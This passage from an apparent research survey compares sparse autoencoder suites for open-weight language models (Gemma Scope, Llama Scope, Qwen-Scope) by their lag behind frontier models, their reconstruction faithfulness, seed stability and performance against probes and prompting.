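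For every suite except Gemma Scope 2, most of the time gap already existed when the covered model came out. Llama Scope is the extreme case. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and 405B on the same day, so a suite for the 8B model would have been 13.9 points behind the frontier even if it had appeared that day. The 96-day wait added only 0.1 points. Nearly the whole gap comes from the choice of a small model, which is also the kind outside groups can most easily afford to work on.

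On the day it was released, Gemma 2 9B was 6.0 points behind the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. The gap had grown to 9.6 points by the time DeepMind published Gemma Scope, because Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B eight days earlier. Gemma 2 27B, which has SAEs at only three layers, was a little closer, at 6.7 points behind.

Llama Scope did not bring full coverage closer to the best open-weight models, because Gemma 2 9B already had SAEs for every layer and scored higher than the model Llama Scope covers.

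Qwen-Scope has the smallest score gap, and the true figure is probably smaller still. *Qwen-Scope* also covers Qwen3.5 27B, which is likely the strongest model in the suite, but Epoch has no score for it. The table uses the 35B-A3B model instead, with the score of the version that Alibaba hosts as Qwen3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, gave the 27B model 42 points on 13 April, the 35B-A3B model 37 and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B-A17B 45. Epoch's score for the hosted version of that largest model is 146.98. If the 27B model sits in the same relative position on Epoch's index, its score would be about

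144.12 + 5/8 × (146.98 − 144.12) ≈ 145.9

That would cut the score gap to about 5.5 points and the time gap to 175 days, counting from the release of Kimi K2 Thinking. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two indices space models similarly. Artificial Analysis also scored the 27B model nine points below the leading open model at the time, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a gap appears even without Epoch's method.

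### How firm the numbers are

Epoch publishes an uncertainty range with each score. For the first three suites, the ranges of the covered model and the frontier model don't overlap. For Qwen-Scope they overlap slightly, with Qwen3.5 35B-A3B at 140.9 to 149.4 and Kimi K2.6 at 148.6 to 158.0.

The time gaps are less certain, because a small change in a model's score can change which older model counts as the first to reach it. Llama 3.1 8B has the widest range of scores, from 105.5 to 121.3. With the highest score, the first open-weight model to match it would be Llama 3 70B, and the time gap would fall to about six months. With the lowest, the first match would be one of Meta's original LLaMA models from February 2023, and the gap would be about twenty months.

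A newer calculation makes some of the covered models look considerably further behind. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemma 2 9B* page listed that model at 113 points, while Epoch AI put Llama 3.1 405B at 128, so the gap for Gemma Scope is 15 points instead of 9.6. Epoch AI's *Gemma 3 27B* page puts that model level with Llama 3.1 405B, which had been out for 17 months when Gemma Scope 2 appeared, so the time gap for that suite could be 17 months instead of 12.

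The table also shows the gap at its smallest, because the gap shrinks when a suite appears and grows again with each new frontier model. If we count only the four large suites, the best fully covered model on 18 December 2025 was still Gemma 2 9B, 27.3 points behind DeepSeek V3.2. Gemma Scope 2 reduced the gap to 15.6 points the next day. By 29 April 2026 it had grown to 20.4 points, and Qwen-Scope then reduced it to 7.3. Smaller releases, such as the transcoders for Qwen3 4B, may have narrowed the gap slightly between these dates.

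### Comparing sizes

Parameter counts give a simpler comparison, but a more misleading one. In July 2024, the largest model that Gemma Scope fully covered had 9 billion parameters, and the open frontier had 405 billion:

405 / 9 = 45 times

In December 2025, Gemma Scope 2 reached 27 billion, while Kimi K2 had a trillion:

1,000 / 27 ≈ 37 times

For April 2026, the largest of the leading open-weight models appears to have been DeepSeek V4, which came out on 24 April, six days before Qwen-Scope. Fortune (2026) gives its size as 1.6 trillion parameters. The largest dense model in Qwen-Scope, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, has 27 billion:

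1,600 / 27 ≈ 59 times

The largest model wasn't necessarily the best. DeepSeek V4 scores 149.73, below Kimi K2.6, which belongs to Moonshot's line of one-trillion-parameter models. The ratio for April 2026 would again be 37 if calculated against Kimi K2.6.

The size ratios of 45, 37 and 59 don't establish a trend, because they compare total parameters across different architectures. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, and Gemma 3 27B uses all 27 billion, so Kimi is 1.2 times as large in parameters used per token.

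Training compute differs in the same way. Epoch estimates that Meta used about 88 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as Google used for Gemma 2 9B, but that Moonshot used only about 1.8 times as much for Kimi K2 Thinking as Google did for Gemma 3 27B. Yet the score gap was larger in December 2025 than in July 2024, so the covered model's smaller size can't be the main reason it was so far behind by then.

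Gemma 3's age and type probably matter more. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 came out eight or nine months later, and both can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which Gemma 3 normally does not. Gemma Scope 2 gave researchers tools for every layer of a 27B chat model, but they had no comparable set for the kind of reasoning model that by then led the open-weight field.

The total parameter count still matters for building a suite, because all the experts have to be in memory even if most are unused on a given token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, with 104 billion used on each token. That is 104 times as many parameters in total as a 27B dense model, but about 4 times as many in use. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. Gemma 2 9B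 needs about 18 gigabytes at the usual 2 bytes per parameter and fits on one good GPU.

An SAE for K3 would need only about twice as many parameters as one for Gemma 2 9B with the same number of latents, because K3 works with 7,168 numbers per token, twice as many as Gemma 2 9B. K3 also has 93 layers to Gemma 2 9B's 42, so recording one vector per layer would produce about 4.4 times as much data for each token. A large company could easily store that much data, while everyone else would find it harder to run the model at all than to store the data.

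### DeepSeek R1 and the price of coverage

Goodfire trained two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, which scores 139.71 on Epoch's index and became the leading open-weight model on its release on 20 January 2025. The largest Qwen3 model came within a tenth of a point in late April, and DeepSeek's update of R1 overtook the original on 28 May. If both SAEs were public by late April, their score gap was zero. The time gap was 66 to 91 days, all of it lag between R1's release and that of the SAEs, because no open-weight model had reached R1's score earlier.

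But two dictionaries are far fewer than a suite contains. Llama 3.3 70B similarly got only one SAE, which Goodfire published in January 2025, when the model was 5.6 points behind DeepSeek V3. Until then, no model had been that close to the best open-weight model when its full suite came out.

Sorting the releases by score gap also sorts them by how much of the model they cover:

| Release | Score gap | Coverage |
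|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek R1 | 0 if public before 28 May 2025 | two SAEs |
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | one layer |
| Qwen-Scope | 7.3, or about 5.5 for the 27B model | every layer, residual stream only |
| Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2 9B | 9.6 | every layer, three sites |
| Llama Scope | 14.0 | every layer, three sites and transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 15.6 | every layer, three sites and transcoders, base and chat versions |

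Six releases are too few to prove a rule, and slightly different scores would change the order in the middle. But there are two plausible reasons for a trade-off. A broad suite costs more for a large model, which pushes publishers towards small ones. A broad suite also takes longer to build, and better open-weight models come out in the meantime. The gap for Gemma 3 27B grew by 6.9 points while DeepMind prepared its broadest suite.

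Money doesn't explain every choice. Alibaba could have covered its Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, which was only 4.4 points behind Kimi K2.6 on the day Qwen-Scope came out. It may have decided that too few outsiders could run a model that large to justify a suite. DeepMind didn't have that option, because 27B is the largest size of Gemma 3 and Google keeps its most capable models closed.

For most of the period from January 2025 to June 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai between them had the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index, but none of the four large suites came from these developers. Alibaba led for about three months in 2025 with a 235B model that Qwen-Scope doesn't cover.

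No large suite has therefore been both broad and close to the frontier. Qwen-Scope has come closest so far, partly because it covers less at each layer. Other researchers have since filled some of its gaps, but for smaller and older models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, including the 1.7B, 4B and 8B sizes, at the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. These models were more than a year old when the paper appeared.

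Suites by individuals haven't narrowed the gap much either. Kruger's SAEs cover every layer of Gemma 4 31B, but Artificial Analysis scored that model at 39 in April 2026, three points below Qwen3.5 27B and twelve below GLM-5.1.

### From Qwen-Scope to December 2026

The best open-weight model has changed several times since Qwen-Scope came out. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took the lead on Epoch's index in June 2026 with 152.72, which widened the gap to Qwen3.5 35B-A3B from 7.3 points to 8.6. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. None of the four large suites covers either Kimi model or DeepSeek V4. Someone may have uploaded a dictionary for one of them without much notice, as has happened with other models, but a single dictionary would only put that model in the same position as R1.

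Epoch's August scores predate K3.1 Pro, so the current gap in Epoch's points can only be estimated roughly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis, on which K3.1 Pro scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch's August score for Claude Fable 5 is 161.00. If K3.1 Pro would score at least that high with Epoch, the gap to Qwen3.5 35B-A3B is now about 17 points or more, over twice what it was in April. The time gap grows daily and was 498 days on 5 December 2026.

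Qwen3.8 27B is newer than the models in Qwen-Scope, so including it might reduce both figures. But the SAEs in *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* suit only code, so they are weak evidence that suites have caught up with the best open-weight models.

The best closed models are even further ahead. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and a closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models, DeepSeek R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Epoch's figures are similar, with open-weight models trailing by about four months and 8 points on average since January 2026, though Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at only 5 points on 1 September. These numbers may understate the gap,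 because Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to well-known benchmarks. The undated post *How far behind are open models?* supports this, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The models with suites trail the best closed models by the sum of both gaps. When Qwen-Scope came out, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was 7.3 points behind Kimi K2.6, which was another 9.9 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

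## How faithfully do the dictionaries reproduce the models?

The dictionaries capture most of the information in a model's activations, but what they miss makes the model's predictions worse. When He and colleagues replaced the activations in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B with reconstructions from a wide SAE, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about 15%. An accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that the latents match the concepts a model uses. Retraining a dictionary from a different random start can change most of its latents, and dictionaries for models with random weights can look almost as interpretable as those for trained models.

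### Delta loss and unexplained variance

A language model's loss is its average prediction error: the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. To measure delta loss, researchers replace the real activation x at one site with the dictionary's reconstruction x̂, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare:

delta loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x

A delta loss of 0 means the replacement left the model's average loss unchanged. With natural logarithms, a delta loss of 0.1 multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token, taken across all tokens, by e^−0.1, or about 0.90.

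The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ignores predictions and compares the vectors themselves:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A perfect dictionary has an FVU of 0, and one that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1.

Llama Scope reports "explained variance" as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², which is easier to score well on because it compares the error with the activation's whole length instead of its distance from the mean. Suppose a model's activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often. A useless dictionary that always outputs the mean, (10, 0), has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 1, but its explained variance by this formula is 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. The Llama Scope and Gemma Scope variance figures are therefore not comparable.

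Dictionaries with similar FVU can also differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three sites in Gemma 2, but a consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream than at the attention and MLP outputs. They suggest this is because every later layer depends on the stream, while a single sublayer adds only a small part of it. For example, suppose the stream has a squared length of 100 and an MLP adds a vector with a squared length of 4. Missing half of the MLP's output would put a squared error of 2 into the stream, while missing only a tenth of the stream would leave an error of 10.

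### Results for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3

Both Gemma Scope papers plot delta loss against L0, and the curves are more useful for comparing settings than for quoting single values. For the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents and found that wider ones had lower delta loss at the same L0. McDougall and colleagues found the same for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B. Raising L0 also lowered delta loss in that model, but neither width nor L0 had much effect on how interpretable its latents were.

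He et al. tested their SAEs on 50 million tokens held out from training. The ranges below are approximate readings from their charts for the residual stream at three of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They cover dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents, and include both the TopK SAEs (L0 about 50) and older ReLU SAEs the team trained for comparison (L0 up to about 150).

| Layer | Delta loss | Explained variance, by their formula |
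|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| 15 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| 23 | 0.30 to 0.54 | 0.68 to 0.76 |

Wide TopK SAEs did best. The one at layer 15, with 131,072 latents, had a delta loss of 0.162, which is the 15% fall in probability mentioned above. The SAEs at layer 23 raised the loss about three times as much as those at layer 7, even though they explained at least as much variance, so ranking the layers by explained variance alone would put them in the wrong order.

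He et al. write that their residual-stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on every measure. But their charts for delta loss match DeepMind's results instead. SAEs on the attention output raised the loss by about 0.01 or less, while those on the residual stream raised it by under 0.1 to about 1, depending on the layer.

All these tests insert one dictionary at a time. A researcher who traces a computation through the whole model may want to insert dozens at once, and the dictionaries' errors could add up.

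### Other languages, longer texts and chat models

Dictionaries work best on text like their training text. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Gemma 2 9B. The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the cause is the dictionaries' training text, which was mostly English. The dictionaries are therefore likely to miss more when Gemma 2 processes German or Finnish.

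Performance fell less on longer texts. He et al. trained their SAEs on 1,024-token passages, then tested two from layer 15 on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55.

Like DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the Llama Scope SAEs transferred well from the base model to the chat model. When He and colleagues ran 4,000 conversations through the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. With the wide layer 15 SAE, delta loss was 0.090 in the chat model and 0.162 in the base model. They warn that the lower loss doesn't mean the SAE fits the chat model better, because predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

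When Lieberum and colleagues measured Gemma 2's loss on users' prompts instead of the model's replies, inserting a base-model SAE sometimes improved the chat model's predictions. Developers don't train chat models to predict what users will write, so the original activations aren't especially good for that task, and a negative delta loss there doesn't show that the SAE reproduces them faithfully. Some base-model SAEs also fail to transfer, as Tawfeek's test on Gemma 4 E4B showed.

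### Transcoders and the linear path

At the same L0, transcoders raised Gemma 2 2B's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference without settling on one. Transcoders may scale less well to larger models, or to Gemma's gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of neuron values together. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. The two projects also used different training methods, and one project's code may contain an error.

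The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders because their task is harder. Researchers may accept a higher delta loss to be able to trace the computation.

For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues compared transcoders with and without the linear skip path. At the same L0, the path lowered the FVU of both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. It also gave simpler graphs in a test on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, though they show this for only one prompt. The drawback is that no latent describes what goes through the linear path.

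### Errors that wider dictionaries leave behind

If a dictionary misses part of an activation only because it has too few latents, a wider one should fix the problem. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They collected about 247,000 activations and looked for the matrix B that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation itself:

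x − x̂ = B x + r

An SAE's error is the sum of a linear function of its input, Bx (the linear error), and a remainder, r (the nonlinear error). The linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the total error, depending on the SAE.

As the dictionaries got wider at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It fell somewhat at the other layers examined closely, though fewer SAEs were available there to establish the trend. Allowing more latents to fire on each token also reduced the nonlinear error.

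To check whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. They took both parts, which were about equally large, from a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of the 9B model. The SAE trained on the linear part had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with about 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear part. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher for interpretability. The gaps are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary could still learn.

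The nonlinear error matters because it contributed to delta loss roughly in proportion to its size. Engels and colleagues tried to reduce it by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model worked better, each predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, but most of it remained unexplained.

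DeepMind tried another remedy in Gemma Scope 2, which was to train for the model's predictions as well as for the activation. McDougall and colleagues finished training a few of their dictionaries with

loss = (‖x − x̂‖² + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

where KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move when x̂ replaces x. The factor α scales KL to the size of the reconstruction error, and β sets its relative weight, so β = 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training and β = 1 weights the two equally. This directs a dictionary towards the errors that matter most for prediction. It could therefore lower delta loss while leaving much of the activation unexplained.

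### Feature splitting and absorption

Wider dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. He et al. examined a latent that responds to historical events harmful to humanity, taken from a 32,768-latent dictionary for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Among its nearest neighbours, 24 of which came from the 131,072-latent dictionary, they found latents for wars, pandemics, climate change and similar topics. Only the 131,072-latent dictionary had a latent just for Brexit. The closest match in the smaller dictionaries was a general latent for historical movements.

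These latents are close together. The least similar pair in the group had a cosine similarity of 0.28 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), while the highest for any pair among 131,072 random directions was 0.10. He and his colleagues conclude that wider dictionaries can find new concepts and don't just recombine old ones, though their evidence is a single cluster.

Splitting becomes a problem when it leaves gaps in the general latent, which is called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for the word "lion", so that the activation for "lion" is (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs two active latents to rebuild it. If the second direction is instead (1, 1) divided by its length, one latent is enough. The reconstruction is still perfect and L0 falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty.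 But the "starts with L" latent no longer fires on "lion", and anyone who reads its label will wrongly expect it to.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for feature splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, using classifiers that identified a word's first letter from only k latents. When k rose from 1 to 2, accuracy jumped for the letter L, a sign that the feature had split between latents, but hardly changed for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in wider or sparser ones. So although wider SAEs give better reconstructions, their individual latents are less reliable as detectors.

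Matryoshka training, which DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2, counters absorption by also training the first few latents to rebuild activations on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two versions, in which the sizes of the nested groups either stay fixed or change randomly from batch to batch. Suppose the first group in the "lion" example contains only the "starts with L" latent. The group's squared error on "lion" is 2 if the latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires with a value of 1, so training now favors keeping it active, even though this raises L0.

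The method helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear in every training run or at every sparsity level. McDougall and colleagues still list it as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve feature splitting.

Another problem is that some latents fire too often. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of these in SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope 2 uses a frequency penalty that can remove them. The reason for the penalty is that frequent latents tend to be harder to interpret, though McDougall and colleagues found only a slight difference in Gemma 3 1B. The penalty may partly counteract Matryoshka training, because general latents often should fire frequently.

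### Different seeds, different latents

A dictionary starts training with random values, which a number called the seed determines. If SAEs recovered a fixed list of features from the model, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

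SAEs trained with different seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,072 latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Many unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated. A researcher who searched only the second SAE for this concept and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked it.

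The overlap depends on how the SAEs are set up and trained. Longer training increased it, while more latents reduced it. Older ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one of several possible useful ways to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's own features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that how an SAE functions does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

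Users can't check whether a latent reappears under a different seed in the first Gemma Scope, because DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in it. Paulo and Belrose warn that the shared seed probably also explains why another group found it easy to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four layers with the widest choice of dictionaries, so users can make this check only at those layers.

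### Interpretability scores and random models

Researchers also ask people or language models whether the latents make sense. Human raters found the latents of JumpReLU, TopK and a third SAE design about equally interpretable. These SAEs had 131,072 latents each and covered layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 latents from three layers on a scale from 1 (no pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). They checked some by hand and judged about 10% uninterpretable. The ratings used only the 20 passages that activate each latent most strongly, so they could miss less consistent behaviour at lower activations.

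A high automated interpretability score doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they made a trained model's input meaningless by using a new random vector every time a token appeared.

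Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and an L0 of 32. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels on new passages. For the 6.9B model, the test results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control in reconstruction error. Delta loss is not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts badly with or without the SAE.

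The latents from random models may describe something real but simple. A random network still receives different vectors for different words, and Heap and colleagues suggest that it may largely preserve that structure. Latents in the random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth. In the trained models, they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and testing a random model alongside the trained one.

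Scores for trained and random models don't always overlap. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. Other researchers found much more structure in models trained on chess than in random ones.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reverses the test by using real models and leaving parts of the SAE random. When the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values, the SAE harmed the model's predictions only modestly more than a fully trained one. When the decoder's values could change slightly from their random start, the SAE came close to trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. An SAE can therefore have low delta loss even if training hasn't found meaningful directions.

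### No agreed measure of quality

Both Gemma Scope papers, published more than a year apart, state that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested existing measures, including those in SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. An automated interpretability score for one Gemma Scope SAE (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents) averaged 0.839 over five runs. Chanin calculates from the variation between runs that a difference of less than 0.016 between two SAEs could be due to chance.

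Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and reconstruction measures also gave good results for random models. Two measures in the collection can get worse as an SAE trains. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored worse on one of these two measures than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

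Nobody can date a model's first faithful suite without an agreed measure of faithfulness. If a suite had to keep delta loss below 0.2 in the residual stream of every layer, the wide Llama Scope SAEs would pass at layers 7 and 15 but fail at layer 23, so Llama 3.1 8B would not have had a faithful suite in October 2024. With a limit of 0.6, all three layers would pass. Both limits are arbitrary, and neither tests whether training with another seed would have produced the same latents.

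A suite's release date marks when outsiders gained access to its dictionaries and could begin testing them. Treating the release as a scientific milestone would require at least the delta loss and L0 for every layer, a comparison between seeds and a test against a random model. Llama Scope provides the delta loss and L0 for every layer, and Gemma Scope 2 makes the seed comparison possible at four layers of each model. A count of release dates would treat these suites the same as Kruger's suite for Gemma 4 31B, which came without even a reconstruction error.

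## Do dictionary features beat simpler methods in practice?

Dictionary features usually don't beat simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In tests on Gemma 2, classifiers trained on labelled examples detected concepts better than SAE latents did, and a plain instruction in the prompt steered the model better. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows in advance what to look for. Alibaba reports several practical successes with Qwen-Scope, but it tested only some of them against good alternatives.

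### Probes, steering vectors and prompts

If a latent captures a concept that the model represents, people should be able to use it to detect that concept in the model's activations or to change the model's behavior. Simpler methods can do both, so the question is whether latents do at least as well.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation x and estimates the probability that a concept is present:

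p = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training fits w and b to labelled examples with and without the concept.

Adding a steering vector v, like turning up a latent, adds a direction to the activation at a chosen strength, but v needn't come from an SAE. One easy way to get v is to take the average activation on texts with the concept and subtract the average on texts without it. If texts about baseball average (4, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), then v is (3, 0), and adding it moves an ordinary activation towards the baseball ones.

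Prompting needs no access to activations. A user can steer a model towards baseball by telling it to mention baseball, and can detect baseball in a text by asking a language model whether the topic appears.

An SAE latent can serve as both a probe and a steering vector, because its encoder direction can be used to detect a concept and its decoder direction to steer the model. An SAE learns its directions without labels, while a probe learns one from a small labelled set. Someone who downloads a finished suite still has to find the right latent.

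### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *AxBench*, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so each concept came with a latent that supposedly matched it. For each concept, they generated 144 training texts, half of which contained it, and about 72 test texts. They made some test texts hard by using a related word in a different sense.

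The steering test had the model answer ordinary instructions while its activations were changed. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5.

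The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
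| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Bad labels caused most of the SAEs' shortfall in detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training texts, their detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the linear probe's. A classifier that used only word counts did about as well.

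Better labels didn't help with steering. The latents that detected a concept best steered slightly worse than the ones with matching labels, and the linear probe's direction steered worse than either. A direction that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

Dana Arad and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents, and proposed an "output score" to estimate which latents can steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used this score in a new comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, they looked for latents that fired on posts with a given tag and seldom on others, dropped those with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

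With latents chosen this way, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it on several forums, but it still scored below prompting. Leaving out the output score lowered the results only modestly. Random latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found.

The retest shows that some latents steer well, but it was easier than the original test. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas a user usually starts with a concept and hopes the dictionary has a latent for it. The LoRA score also came from the original 500 concepts. Prompting scored higher on the simpler Stack Exchange tags than on those concepts, so LoRA might have too.

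### Detection with scarce data and new jailbreaks

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 adjustable weights and can easily fit accidental patterns in a small or messy training set. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama Scope. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

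Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated a researcher who must choose a method before seeing the test answers. This researcher tries five standard classifiers on the raw activations, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on the test set. If SAEs are useful, adding SAE probes to the options should raise the final score. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. They also cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half the labels. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average score in any of these conditions.

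Dictionary features did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who read its label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in both languages.

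Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues, who write in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", think a weak baseline could explain that advantage. Their own SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when every method read only the last token, and on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The figure fell to 8.7% once the comparison included an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to read.

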